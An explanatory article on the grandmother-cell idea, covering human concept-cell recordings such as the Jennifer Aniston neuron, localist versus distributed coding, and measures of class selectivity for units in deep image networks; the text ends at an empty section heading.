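# Grandmother cells and class-selective units in deep neural networks

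## What is a grandmother cell, and what would count as one in a neural network?

A grandmother cell is a hypothetical brain cell that stands for one person or thing. In the strict sense, it responds to every appearance of that person or thing and to nothing else. A cell for your own grandmother would fire when you saw her face, the back of her head or an old photograph of her, but not when you saw other people's grandmothers. Neuroscientists have argued since about 1970 over whether brains contain such cells. The debate now extends to deep neural networks, which are programs that pass numbers through many layers of simple computing elements, or units, and learn a task from examples. Some units in a trained network respond much more to one sort of input, such as monarch butterflies, than to any other, and researchers often compare them to grandmother cells. Whether the comparison holds depends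 a good deal on the definition of "grandmother cell", which people have never quite agreed on.

### Origin of the term

The serious version of the idea came first, in 1967, when the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski proposed that single neurons high in the visual system stand for complex things such as faces, hands, places and emotional expressions. He called them "gnostic" neurons, from the Greek for knowledge. Konorski was extending the work of David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, as Gross (2002) recounts in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*. Hubel and Wiesel had shown that cells early in the visual pathway respond to simple patterns, and that cells further along combine those signals and respond to more specific patterns over a wider stretch of the retina. They thought these stages explained only a small part of how animals see shapes, and Konorski supposed that the progression continued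 beyond them. He also knew of patients who could no longer recognise faces after damage to one part of the brain, which suggested to him that gnostic neurons of the same kind sit together in one area.

The joke came about two years later from Jerome Lettvin, a neuroscientist at MIT who had not heard of Konorski's proposal. Lettvin told his students about a fictional neurosurgeon, Akakhi Akakhievitch, who finds some 18,000 neurons that respond to a mother and to nothing else. A stuffed mother sets them off as well as a live one, and so does a caricature or a view of her back. Into his office staggers Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of Philip Roth's novel *Portnoy's Complaint*, and Akakhievitch removes every one of the cells. Portnoy wakes up remembering the blintzes he ate on Thursdays and the red dress that used to walk around the house, with no idea who cooked the blintzes or wore the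 dress. He still understands what a mother is; he has lost his own. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells. (Gross's essay dates the story to 1967 in one place and to about 1969 in another. Roth's novel came out in 1969, so the later date is the likelier.)

The phrase "grandmother cell" passed from laboratory jokes into journals and then textbooks, where it is often used as a straw man in discussions of rival theories. Barwich (2019) argues in *The Value of Failure in Science* that scientists never turned the metaphor into a technical term. Nobody settled whether the cell would respond only to sight or also to a voice or a smell, or whether it would represent *my* grandmother or *a* grandmother.

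### Four claims in one phrase

Calling a unit a grandmother cell may mean that it responds to every instance of a particular thing, that it responds to nothing else, that no other unit has the same function, or that the system depends on it. People tend to conflate these claims, but each needs its own test because a unit can satisfy one without satisfying the others.

To respond to every instance of something, a unit has to ignore many differences between instances. A cell that fires at one photograph of a woman may be responding to her hat. Lettvin's mother cells respond to every instance of a mother, even a stuffed one. The equivalent unit in an image network would respond to all pictures of a kind of thing, including those where it is badly lit or half hidden.

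"Nothing else" is harder to interpret. Read literally, it means that the cell is silent for everything but the one thing, but defenders of the idea reject that reading. The psychologist Bowers (2017), in *Parallel Distributed Processing Theory in the Age of Deep Networks*, describes a unit for the word DOG that fires most strongly to DOG and more weakly, below some threshold, to LOG and FOG. Another defender, Page (2017), in *Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices and complementary learning*, imagines a cell for his great-aunt that would respond a fair amount to his grandmother, who looked like her, and hardly at all to the wrestler Giant Haystacks. The threshold is needed because any unit with a graded response responds most strongly to something, so "responds most strongly to one thing" excludes almost nothing unless there is a level of activity that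 only that thing reaches.

The defenders also restrict the idea to familiar things. In a blog post, *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, Bowers complains that critics keep refuting a theory nobody has held, in which the brain keeps a cell in reserve for every face one might ever meet. Even with that restriction, no experiment can fully establish that a cell responds to only one thing, because one would have to test it on all possible things, as Plaut and McClelland (2010) point out in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, a reply to an earlier paper by Bowers.

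Hardly anyone has defended the claim that there is only one such unit for each familiar thing. In Lettvin's story, the surgeon has to remove 18,000 cells. Gross allows many cells for one grandmother, so losing one or two need not matter, and Page requires only at least one unit per familiar thing. The claim now appears mostly in the objection that a person might forget her grandmother if a single cell died.

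The remaining claim, which Portnoy's operation illustrates, is that the system depends on the unit. Thomas and French (2016), in *Grandmother cells*, accept that highly selective cells exist but doubt that they do anything. They imagine a machine in which a neural network uses a customer's medical measurements to decide whether to serve pie, salad, noodles or steak. Another output of the same network lights a lamp, red for pie, green for salad and so on. An onlooker can tell from the lamp exactly what the customer will get, but breaking the lamp would not change what the machine serves.

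Thomas and French describe three ways a brain might wire its grandmother cells. "Dead-end" cells, like the lamp, feed into nothing. "Bottleneck" cells carry nearly all the signal that leads to "Hi, Grandma", so losing them would abolish recognition of that one person. "Integrated" cells contribute to the greeting alongside a larger population that could produce it without them. Thomas and French think the integrated arrangement is the most likely in real brains. Someone who only recorded the cells' activity could not tell the three kinds apart.

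When researchers test whether a network depends on a unit by removing it, performance may not change if many other units do the same job, even though removing all of them would severely impair it. A harmless removal is therefore evidence that the particular unit is not indispensable, but only weak evidence about whether units of its kind do useful work.

### Localist, sparse and distributed codes

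The dispute about single cells is part of a more general question about how a set of units can represent a set of things. In *Distributed Representations* (1986), Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart drew the distinction between local and distributed codes that most later writers use. In a local (or localist) code, each thing has its own unit. In a distributed code, each thing is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many things. A sparse code is a distributed code in which only a small share of the units is active at once.

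Suppose a network has six units, each either on (1) or off (0), and has to represent four animals.

| | Localist | Sparse | Dense distributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 100000 | 110000 | 110100 |
| Dog | 010000 | 011000 | 101010 |
| Horse | 001000 | 000110 | 011001 |
| Hen | 000100 | 000011 | 000111 |
| Share of units on | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Patterns available | 6 | 15 | 64 |

In the localist column, unit 1 means cat, so an observer who sees it on knows what the network is representing. In the dense column, unit 1 is on for both cat and dog, and unit 2 for both cat and horse, so an observer has to look at several units together. The bottom row shows the drawback of the localist code, which is that it has fewer patterns available. Six units give six patterns with one on at a time, fifteen with two on at a time, and 2⁶ = 64 in any combination. With *N* units, a localist code gives *N* patterns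 and a dense code gives up to 2ᴺ, a gap that becomes enormous long before *N* reaches the number of neurons in a brain, as Földiák and Endres (2008) explain in *Sparse coding*.

Besides capacity, the codes differ in how learning generalizes. If the network learns that cats have fur by strengthening connections from the active units, some of that learning passes to dogs in the sparse code, because cat and dog share unit 2, but none does in the localist code. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a person who hears that chimpanzees like onions and then thinks it a little more likely that gorillas do. If unit 1 is destroyed, the localist network can no longer represent cats, unless one of the two spare units duplicates it, while the four dense patterns remain distinct. However, Földiák, in *Sparse coding in the primate cortex*, credits local codes with very fast learning, no interference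 between items and no limit on how many items can be active together. A dense code can hold only one item at a time, because overlaid patterns blend. He rates sparse codes well on nearly every criterion.

A unit in a sparse code can also be mistaken for a grandmother cell. In the sparse column, unit 1 is on for the cat and off for the other three animals, exactly like the cat unit in the localist code. But if we add a fox with the pattern 100100, unit 1 responds to the fox as well, so it was never a cat unit. The sparser the code, the more things an experimenter must test to discover that a unit responds to more than one of them.

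Plaut and McClelland argue that a code is localist or distributed only relative to a particular set of things. Their example is a well-known model of reading that has a layer of letter units below a layer of word units. The letter layer is localist for letters but distributed for words, because each word activates several letter units and each letter unit serves many words. Similarly, unit 2 of the sparse code in the table is part of a distributed code for animals but is a localist unit for household pets. The reading model also provides a clear example of dependence, because removing its single unit for *time* leaves it unable to recognize *time* as a word.

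### The parts of a network

Each unit in an artificial network receives numbers from other units, multiplies each by a connection strength (a weight), adds up the results and outputs a number of its own. That output is the unit's activation. Many networks apply a rule known as ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which leaves a positive sum as it is and replaces a negative one with zero. Units that follow this rule are often completely silent. One unit in AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network from 2012, output exactly zero for more than four in five of the 721,536 photographs on which Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) recorded it for *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs?*

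Units are arranged in layers. The image enters at one end, each layer processes the output of the layer before it, and the output layer produces the answer. The layers in between are called hidden layers.

AlexNet and many other image networks are convolutional, meaning their earlier layers consist of filters. A filter is a small learned pattern of weights that the network applies at every position of the image. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each covering a patch of 11 by 11 pixels and moving four pixels at a time. One might respond to a slanting edge anywhere in the image. The grid of responses that a filter gives is its feature map. Researchers usually use "unit" in a convolutional layer to mean the whole filter with its feature map. To measure how strongly a unit responds to an image, they reduce the grid to one number, often its largest value. AlexNet's fifth and last convolutional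 layer has 256 filters. After it come two hidden layers of 4,096 ordinary units each, and then the output layer.

Ablation means switching a unit off, usually by fixing its activation at zero, to see how the network performs without it. For a filter, the entire feature map is set to zero. If a ReLU unit's activation is already zero for a picture, ablating it cannot change the network's output for that picture. So ablating a unit that met the strict definition, with zero activation for every picture outside one class, could reduce accuracy only on that class.

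### Why only hidden units count as evidence

AlexNet learned from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs that people had sorted into 1,000 classes, and its output layer has one unit for each class. During training, the target output for a picture of a tiger shark is 1 at the tiger-shark unit and 0 at the other 999. The training procedure adjusts the weights to bring the network's output closer to this target. The designers therefore chose a localist code for the output layer in advance, so finding a tiger-shark unit there does not show how the network would represent tiger sharks without that choice.

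Even after training, output units make mistakes. AlexNet put the right class first for only a little over half of the roughly 1.3 million photographs that Gale and colleagues ran through it. Still, output units differ greatly from hidden ones. For each of some 3,300 units, Gale and colleagues had a program generate images that excite the unit as much as possible, and asked volunteers whether the images had some object, animal or place in common. Volunteers said yes 71% of the time for output units, but only about 21% of the time for units in the fifth and sixth layers. A survey that mixed output and hidden units would therefore greatly overstate how much the hidden units resemble grandmother cells. This is a real risk, as Bowers, who thinks deep networks do learn localist units, notes that most reports of recognisable images of this kind come from output units.

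Training does not specify what a unit in a hidden layer should represent. In the strictest test that Gale and colleagues apply, a unit is localist for a class if every picture of that class activates it more than any picture outside the class does. A threshold can then separate the class from every other picture in the test. An experimenter can test every unit in a network on more than a million pictures, which no one can do with a brain. The experimenter has to search the rest of the layer to learn whether other units are selective for the same class, and ablate the unit to learn whether the network depends on it.

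### Classes, categories, concepts and features

Researchers can describe a unit as selective for a class, a category or a concept. A class is a label from the network's training, such as "monarch butterfly". A category is a broad grouping that brain-imaging researchers test for, such as faces or scenes, and may not be among the training labels. A concept is anything people can name, including colours, textures and parts of objects. For example, a network trained only to tell bedrooms from kitchens may contain a unit that responds to lamps, which are a concept but not a class for that network.

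Coltheart (2017), in *Grandmother cells and the distinction between local and distributed representation*, reserves "grandmother cell" for a unit that responds to a single object, such as one's own car, and uses Konorski's word "gnostic" for a unit that responds to all cars. By that rule, a unit that responded to all monarch butterflies and nothing else would be a gnostic unit rather than a grandmother cell, because monarch butterflies are a category and not an individual. Bowers calls one's grandmother a "familiar category", but Coltheart objected, in a comment under the blog post, that she is a single thing and not a category. The ordinary meaning of "category" supports Coltheart. The distinction matters little for networks, since Coltheart counts both kinds of unit as local codes and image classifiers mostly learn categories rather than individuals.

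A feature is whatever a unit responds to, whether or not anyone has a word for it. The AlexNet unit that outputs zero for most photographs responds strongly to many pictures of monarch butterflies, and by some measures it counts as a monarch detector. But it also outputs zero for 72 photographs of monarchs. Gale and colleagues think it responds to an unidentified feature that is more common in monarchs than in other classes.

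## Do brains contain grandmother cells?

Some neurons in the human brain respond to pictures of one person and to almost nothing else shown in a test. Finding out whether such a neuron would also respond to things outside the test is much harder, and most neuroscientists expect that it would. Bowers counts himself among "a few oddballs" for taking the idea of grandmother cells seriously.

### The Jennifer Aniston neuron

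The best-known recordings of this kind come from *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005), which studied eight people with severe epilepsy. Surgeons had already put electrodes into the patients' brains to find where their seizures began. The electrodes reached the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and matters for forming memories. In a screening session, each patient looked at about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. In a later session, the researchers showed three to eight different views of each person or thing whose picture had set off at least one neuron. A typical later session used 89 pictures, mostly views of the same 14 or so people and things, and each picture appeared six times for one second.

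Over 21 sessions, the researchers recorded 993 units, or sources of electrical spikes. Of these, 343 were single neurons and 650 were "multi-units", small groups of neurons whose spikes they could not separate. Only 132 units responded clearly to any picture, and on average those responded to 2.8% of the pictures in the test. The researchers then tested whether a unit's activity separated all the pictures of one subject, such as Halle Berry, from the rest better than it separated 99 randomly chosen sets of the same size. Of the 51 units that passed, 38 responded to people, six to landmarks, five to animals and two to food.

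One neuron in a patient's left hippocampus fired about five spikes for each of seven photographs of Jennifer Aniston, and few or none for the other 80 pictures, including those of Aniston with Brad Pitt. In another patient, a neuron responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, Berry dressed as Catwoman and the letters of her name. In a third patient, a multi-unit responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the Opera House, so the response followed what the patient thought the picture showed.

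Eight of the 51 units responded to two different people or things. Six of the eight were multi-units, in which two neurons might each have supplied one of the responses, so only two of the 30 single neurons responded to both. But that count depends heavily on which pictures the patients saw. In *Scientific American*'s *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept* (2013), three of the discoverers, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga, Itzhak Fried and Christof Koch, describe testing the Aniston neuron again the next day with many more pictures related to her. It also fired to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the television series *Friends*. A neuron that responded to Luke Skywalker also fired to Yoda, and another responded to Quian Quiroga himself and to other researchers who had been working with the patient.

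One could still say that the first neuron represents the blonde women in *Friends* and the second represents Jedi. The three discoverers accept this, but say it makes the question one of semantics. It also makes the hypothesis very hard to refute, since one can define a new category to fit almost any new response. The discoverers prefer to call the neurons "concept cells".

### How many other things would it respond to?

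In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006) tried to estimate how many things a neuron like this responds to in total, including things the patient was never shown. They start from sparseness, *a*, which is the fraction of the things known to a person that one neuron responds to. If the person knows *U* things, a grandmother cell has *a* = 1/*U*, while in a fully distributed code *a* is about 1/2.

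Suppose a neuron responds to *k* of the *n* images in a test, and let *a* be the fraction of all the things a person knows that the neuron responds to. If every value of *a* was equally likely before the test, then by Bayes' rule the probability of each value is now proportional to *a*ᵏ(1 − *a*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. If the neuron responds to one of 100 images, the most likely value of *a* is 1%, but one can be 95% sure only that *a* is below about 4.6%. In someone who knows 20,000 things, such a neuron could respond to 900 of them.

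A single neuron therefore provides little evidence, and leaving out the neurons that stayed silent would bias the estimate. Waydo and colleagues instead treated each recording session as a whole. They counted how many images had set off at least one neuron in the session, calculated how probable that count was for each value of *a*, and averaged the resulting curves over 34 sessions with 11 patients and 1,425 units. The mean was 0.54%. They then assumed that a typical adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 distinct objects, which implies that each neuron responds to 54 to 162 of them, and rounded this to 50 to 150. (Gale and colleagues cite this as 50 to 150 further images, but the estimate is of distinct things, each of which could appear in any number of images.) The same percentage implies that about five million of the region's roughly one billion neurons respond to each familiar thing.

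The figure is rough. With a looser criterion for what counts as a response, Waydo and colleagues get a sparseness of 1.2%, or 120 to 360 things per neuron. But an electrode in the hippocampus may have more than 100 neurons within range and detect only one to five, because the rest are silent. The researchers also chose pictures that the patients knew well. Both facts suggest that the true sparseness is lower, and Waydo and colleagues regard their estimate as an upper bound.

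They also assume that every neuron is equally sparse, which fits the data less well. The model predicts that about 16 units per session should respond to about 18 images. About eight units responded, to about 16 images, so fewer units responded than expected and each responded to more images. We would expect this if neurons differed considerably in selectivity. Collins and Jin (2006), in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, estimate a range of sparseness from the 2005 data instead of a single value. They conclude that a grandmother-cell code could be efficient, but only if other cells provide a distributed code alongside it.

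Even so, the estimate shows why a test with about 100 images cannot establish that a neuron responds to only one thing. Suppose a neuron responds to 108 of the 20,000 things a patient knows, or 0.54%. If researchers find that it responds to Jennifer Aniston and then show the patient 88 other things picked at random, the chance that it responds to none of them is (1 − 0.0054)⁸⁸, or about 62%. More often than not, a neuron with 107 other triggers would appear to respond only to Aniston. The real tests were weaker because so many of the pictures were repeat views of the same people. A 95% chance of finding another trigger would require showing about 550 different things. Ruling out every other thing would require showing all 20,000, which at six one-second showings each would take 33 hours, while the actual sessions lasted about half an hour.

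Quian Quiroga and colleagues (2005) argue that finding effective pictures so quickly is another reason to doubt exclusivity. If every neuron responded to just one thing in 20,000, then testing 47 units (the average per session) with 94 pictures would produce about one response in every five sessions. They found about six responsive units per session in their later tests. Those tests favoured pictures that had already worked, which inflates the number, but the gap is very wide.

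Waydo and colleagues point out one way this argument could fail. The neurons may signal how recent or familiar a thing is, and may do so for only a few hundred things at a time. Each neuron might then respond to one or a few of them, and the speed of the discovery would be less surprising.

### The dispute in *Psychological Review*

In 2009 Bowers argued in *Psychological Review* that single-cell recordings are compatible with localist coding and do not support the distributed codes that most researchers assume. *An extension of the localist representation theory* (Roy, 2013) quotes his definition, in which a localist unit "codes for one familiar thing" and does not directly help to represent anything else. Because the definition concerns what a unit codes for, not everything it responds to, a cell that responds weakly to Lisa Kudrow could still be an Aniston cell.

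Plaut and McClelland reply that Bowers never says what "codes for" means. They suggest that he is talking about where a network keeps its knowledge, which is in the connections between units. If so, recordings of activity cannot show whether that knowledge is localist or distributed, because both kinds can produce activity spread over many units. They also ask what the other neurons are doing. In one study of monkeys, a single neuron out of 850 responded strongly to one of 27 faces and weakly to another. If the other 849 code for faces outside the test, as a localist could argue, the selective neuron might have responded to some of those faces too.

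The two sides also interpret Waydo's number differently. Bowers suggested that the 50 to 150 things might all be the same person. Plaut and McClelland answer that *a* is a share of distinct things. If each neuron responded to only one thing, a sparseness of at least 0.2% would mean the patient knew at most 500 things, which is far too few. Their answer is right if the neurons represent everything a person knows, but it does not rule out Bowers's interpretation if the neurons track only a few hundred things at a time.

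Their main objection concerns what "one thing" could be. A person's grandmother is a clear case, but Bowers recognised his breakfast toast on a particular morning though he had never seen that piece before. He might have a unit for toast in general, but toast comes in many kinds, and however many units the localist adds, some distinction that matters in some situation will have no unit. If instead every remembered piece of toast has its own unit, and many of these units together recognise the next piece, the code is no longer localist.

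Bowers replied in 2010 that the theory needs a unit only for each class of things that a person treats as equivalent. McClelland needs a unit for one particular tulip on his dining table only if he can tell it from other tulips. Otherwise a general tulip unit will do, and neurons at all the other levels of the visual system can represent how the individual flower looks. Bowers thus answers the worry about running out of neurons, but he also concedes that the tulip unit alone does not represent everything a person sees in the tulip, which is a good part of what Plaut and McClelland were arguing.

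In the same exchange, Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010, *Measuring sparseness in the brain*) instead treat grandmother-cell, localist and distributed codes as regions of one continuum. They would rather measure how sparse a code is than decide which of these names to give it. They think the brain probably uses distributed codes in early sensory areas and sparser ones in higher areas.

Researchers disagree about what counts as a grandmother cell. Bowers counts any neuron whose activity passes some threshold for only one familiar thing or class. Plaut and McClelland require a one-to-one match between units and things, and think recordings can only estimate how far a code is from that. The discoverers of the Aniston neuron think it is plausible that many neurons each respond to a single concept, but that this may be impossible to prove. Roy has the broadest definition, which includes any neuron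 that responds to a category such as animals or houses. Brains clearly contain grandmother cells by that definition, but few people would dispute that. Roy also reports an estimate that 40% of cells in the medial temporal lobe represent particular people or things. In the 2005 data, the 51 invariant units were 39% of the units that responded to anything, but only 5% of all units recorded.

### Does recognition depend on these neurons?

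Thomas and French compare grandmother cells to an indicator lamp that nothing depends on. They draw on an experiment in which researchers recorded 219 neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system, while monkeys sorted pictures into trees and non-trees. Fifty-seven of the neurons responded only to trees or only to non-trees. A computer program used the recordings to identify the category of the picture correctly 83% of the time. The program did about as well without the 57 selective neurons, but much worse without 49 neurons that responded to both categories and more strongly to one.

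The experiment removed neurons only from the program, not from the monkeys. It therefore shows that the other neurons carried enough information to identify a tree, but the monkey's brain may still use the selective ones. The 57 selective neurons were also poor examples of grandmother cells, because none of them responded to every picture in its category.

Thomas and French add that no patient seems ever to have lost the ability to recognise just one person or object. They cite a review of 79 cases in which brain damage had affected knowledge of particular categories, and every loss covered a broad class, such as animals or fruit and vegetables. They would expect narrower losses if grandmother cells mattered, because neurons with similar functions usually sit close together. This is a fair argument against the idea that each person is represented by a small, compact group of cells. But if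 millions of neurons respond to each person, and each of them also responds to dozens of other things, no injury could destroy the ability to recognise one person and spare the rest. The absence of such patients would then be weak evidence about whether selective neurons are useful.

The discoverers of the Aniston neuron largely agree with Thomas and French about recognition. In 1953 a surgeon removed the hippocampus and nearby tissue from both sides of the brain of a patient known as H.M. Afterwards, H.M. could still recognise people and objects but could not form new lasting memories. In Scientific American, Quian Quiroga, Fried and Koch infer from this case that the Aniston neuron was not needed to recognise the actress, but was needed to form new memories involving her. A test of recognition alone would not detect this role in memory.

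### Recordings from 2025 and 2026

More recent human recordings have found many more such neurons, but the sampling problem remains. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (2026) reports 314 units that responded to exactly one picture in the test, 86 of which also responded to the written name of what the picture showed. The paper notes that any of the silent units might also have qualified if the right picture had been in the set.

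Other work suggests that the kind of code depends on what the brain is representing. *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (2025) analyses 721 neurons and finds that the hippocampus represents five broad categories of picture in a distributed way. *Neuronal allocation and sparse coding of episodic memories in the human hippocampus* (2025) finds signs of sparse coding only in the hippocampus, and only for items that people later remembered and that had raised a neuron's firing when first seen. These results fit the division described in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026), in which concept cells in the medial temporal lobe serve memories of events and more distributed codes in the outer cortex serve general knowledge.

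It is less clear whether a neuron's response to a thing stays the same in different contexts, as one would expect of a grandmother cell. *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* (Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports no effect of context in the medial temporal lobe. For words, however, *Linguistic contextualization in the human hippocampus* (Katlowitz, Belanger and colleagues, 2026) finds that the hippocampus responds differently to a word depending on the words before it.

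Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, got round the shortage of test images by using "digital twins", which are deep networks trained on recordings to predict a neuron's responses to images. They had twins of 438 neurons from V1, the first visual area of the monkey's cortex, and 205 from V4, an intermediate area. They ran 1.2 million photographs through the twins and picked out the 15 that each neuron should respond to most and the 15 it should respond to least. A language model wrote captions for these images and summarized them in a short description of what excites or suppresses the neuron. An image generator then made new pictures from the description, and the twin predicted the neuron's response to them.

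For 96% of the V4 neurons, the new pictures produced a predicted response above the 95th percentile for natural images. Random photographs did so for about 10%. The features described are edges and spatial detail in V1, and combinations of shape, colour and texture in V4, all much simpler than a specific person. The descriptions also cover only what excites or suppresses a neuron most, so an accurately described neuron can still respond moderately to thousands of other images. The test pictures were shown only to the twins, not to the monkeys, so the result depends on the accuracy of the twins' predictions.

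A digital twin can process 1.2 million photographs six times each, far more than a monkey could view, because it is an artificial network. Researchers who study an artificial network for its own sake do not need a twin. They will find out whether a unit that responds to one class also responds to another, as the Aniston neuron did to Lisa Kudrow, provided their images include both.

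## How is the selectivity of a unit measured?

One unit in AlexNet is a nearly perfect detector of monarch butterflies by one popular measure and a very poor one by another. Both scores are correct, because a unit can respond to pictures outside the class or fail to respond to pictures in it, and most measures are much more sensitive to one of these errors than to the other.

Suppose we pick a threshold and count every activation above it as a detection. Recall is the share of monarch pictures that are detected. Precision is the share of detected pictures that show monarchs. The false-positive rate is the share of non-monarch pictures that are detected, and specificity is 1 minus that rate. Because precision and the false-positive rate divide by different totals, a unit can have a very low false-positive rate and still have very low precision when the class is rare.

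### Measures that use a threshold

The strict localist test requires every picture of a class to activate the unit more than any picture outside the class does. This test comes closest to the strict idea of a grandmother cell, but a unit can only pass or fail. One mislabelled photograph among hundreds of thousands is enough to fail a unit, and a unit that fails by one photograph gets the same result as one that responds at random.

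Recall at perfect precision is a graded version of the same test. It is the fraction of the class's pictures that activate the unit more than any picture outside the class does. A score of 1 means that the unit passes the strict test. But if the picture that activates the unit most is from outside the class, the score is 0, even if the next thousand are all from inside it. Gale and colleagues therefore also calculate recall at 95% precision, which allows one in 20 of the pictures above the activation threshold to come from outside the class.

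An easier approach is to look at the pictures that activate a unit most and see what they have in common. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014), Zhou, Khosla and colleagues showed paid workers the top 60 pictures for each unit, cut down to the regions that the unit responded to. The workers named the common theme and marked the pictures that did not fit it. A unit's precision is the share of the 60 that fit. Zhou and colleagues looked more closely at units with precision above 75%, which were about 60% of the units in each layer. These were not necessarily object detectors, because the theme could also be a colour or a texture. Gale and colleagues replaced the workers with ImageNet's labels and took the largest share of the 60 that belonged to any one class. Their version is stricter in one respect. If a unit's top pictures show six species of butterfly, a worker would count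 them all as fitting one theme, but the labels would split them into different classes and give the unit a low score.

In every version, pictures ranked below the 60th don't affect the score. If the class has 1,200 pictures, a unit can get a perfect score while responding to only 5% of them. Researchers still use the method, now with a model evaluating the pictures. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* describes showing a vision-language model the top 20 of 50,000 generated images for each unit.

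Powers (2020), in *Evaluation*, warns that precision and recall both mislead unless one knows what score chance alone would produce. His preferred measure is informedness:

informedness = recall + specificity − 1 = recall − false-positive rate

A unit that responds at random has an informedness of about 0, because the same share of class and non-class pictures lies above any threshold. A perfect detector has an informedness of 1. Gale and colleagues report the highest value each unit reaches across all classes and thresholds.

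Informedness does not depend on how rare the class is, which is an advantage for some purposes and a serious drawback for others. Suppose a unit fires for every picture in ten of 1,000 equally large classes, and for no other pictures. For any one of the ten classes, recall is 1 and the false-positive rate is 9/999, so informedness is 0.99, even though nine in ten of the pictures that activate the unit belong to other classes.

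### Measures that use averages or information

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted an index from neuroscience that needs no threshold. They calculate a unit's average activation for each class, take the highest of these class means, and compare it with the mean over all the other classes:

class selectivity index = (highest class mean − mean of the rest) / (highest class mean + mean of the rest)

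For a filter, the index is calculated from activations averaged over the whole feature map. An index of 0 means every class has the same average activation, and an index of 1 means the unit is active only for pictures of one class. At 0.9, the average activation for the favoured class is 19 times the average for the other classes. Gale and colleagues use the same formula and call it class-conditional mean activation selectivity (CCMAS).

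Very different units can have the same average. For example, in an invented data set with 1,000 classes of 1,000 pictures each, one class being teapots, three different units could all average 2 for teapots and 0.1 for everything else. Each would have an index of (2 − 0.1)/(2 + 0.1), or about 0.90.

| | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation for teapots | 20 for 100 of them, 0 for the other 900 | 2 for all of them | 20 for 100 of them, 0 for the other 900 |
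| Activation for other pictures | 0.1 for all of them | 0.1 for all of them | 20 for five in each class, 0 for the rest |
| Class selectivity index | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Precision of the top pictures | 100% | 100% | 2% |
| Recall at perfect precision | 10% | 100% | 0% |
| Maximum informedness for teapots | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.095 |

Unit B passes the strict localist test. Unit A fails to respond to 90% of teapots, as does Unit C, which also responds to 4,995 pictures of other things. Gale and colleagues describe two more extreme hypothetical cases. A unit that responds to only one picture has an index of 1. A unit that responds strongly to everything, but slightly more to one class, has an index of only 0.06, even though the pictures that activate it most all come from that class.

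The index also assumes that activations are never negative, which is true of units that follow the ReLU rule but not of all units. If the class mean is 1 and the rest average −0.5, the formula gives 3. If the rest average −1, it divides by zero. A measure that uses only the order of the activations avoids this problem. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026), a study of language models, ranks sentences by a unit's activation, which can be negative, and calculates average precision. This is done by going down the ranking, calculating at each member of the class the share of sentences so far that are members, and averaging those shares. The result is 1 only if all the members come first.

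Morcos and colleagues point out that a unit with a little information about every class would have a low index. They therefore repeated their analyses with mutual information, which measures how much one can learn about a picture's class from the unit's activation. In bits, it is the sum of *p*(*a*, *c*) log₂[*p*(*a*, *c*)/(*p*(*a*)*p*(*c*))] over all combinations of activation *a* and class *c*. The two measures can move in opposite directions, as when batch normalization, a common training technique, lowered the index in their networks and raised the mutual information.

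Mutual information is a poor way to identify grandmother cells, however. A unit that is on for half of the 1,000 classes and off for the other half carries one bit about the class. A perfect teapot unit carries only about 0.011 bits, because 999 times out of 1,000 it shows only that the picture is not a teapot. One solution is to measure information about a single yes-or-no label, "teapot" or "not teapot", and divide by the most that any unit could carry. Unit B then scores 100%, but so does Unit A, because mutual information does not depend on whether a unit is active or silent for its class. In this artificial example, an activation of exactly 0 identifies a teapot as surely as an activation of 20.

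### Overlap with labelled regions

All these measures treat a picture as a whole. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, measured whether a filter responds at the right place in the picture. They assembled a data set called Broden, in which people had outlined objects, parts and materials, with further labels for scenes, textures and colours. For each filter, they found the activation that only 0.5% of positions across the whole data set exceed. They enlarged each feature map to the size of the picture, marked the positions above that level, and compared the marked area with the labelled area for each of 1,197 concepts. The score is the intersection over union, or IoU:

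IoU = area that is both marked and labelled / area that is marked or labelled or both

with both areas added up over the data set. Bau and colleagues call a filter a detector for a concept if its IoU exceeds 0.04.

This threshold is low, since marked and labelled areas of the same size need to share only about 8% of their positions to pass. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises it as surprisingly low and unexplained. Bau and colleagues do defend it, on the grounds that other thresholds change the number of detectors but leave the ranking of the networks much the same. This justifies using the score to compare networks, as many surveys do, but it is no reason to believe that a filter with an IoU of 0.05 detects buses.

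A better explanation for low scores is that the method marks about 0.5% of positions for every filter, so a concept that fills 5% of the labelled area cannot reach an IoU much above 0.1, even if every marked position falls on it. An IoU of 0.1 may therefore be close to the maximum for one concept and very poor for another, but a single cut-off treats them alike. Bau and colleagues also asked people to check the labels. In AlexNet's fifth layer, among units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels that other people had written.

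Gale and colleagues took 49 filters from three networks that had passed the threshold for bus detectors and tested them on 100,000 ImageNet pictures, 300 of which came from the classes school bus, trolleybus and minibus. Every filter was more active for buses on average, but buses never made up more than 58% of a filter's 100 most active pictures. In one network, a version of GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the filter with the highest IoU had no buses in its top 100. These counts may be too low, since ImageNet gives each picture one label and a street scene in another class may contain a bus, but this is unlikely to account for all 100 of that filter's pictures.

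### One network, many measures

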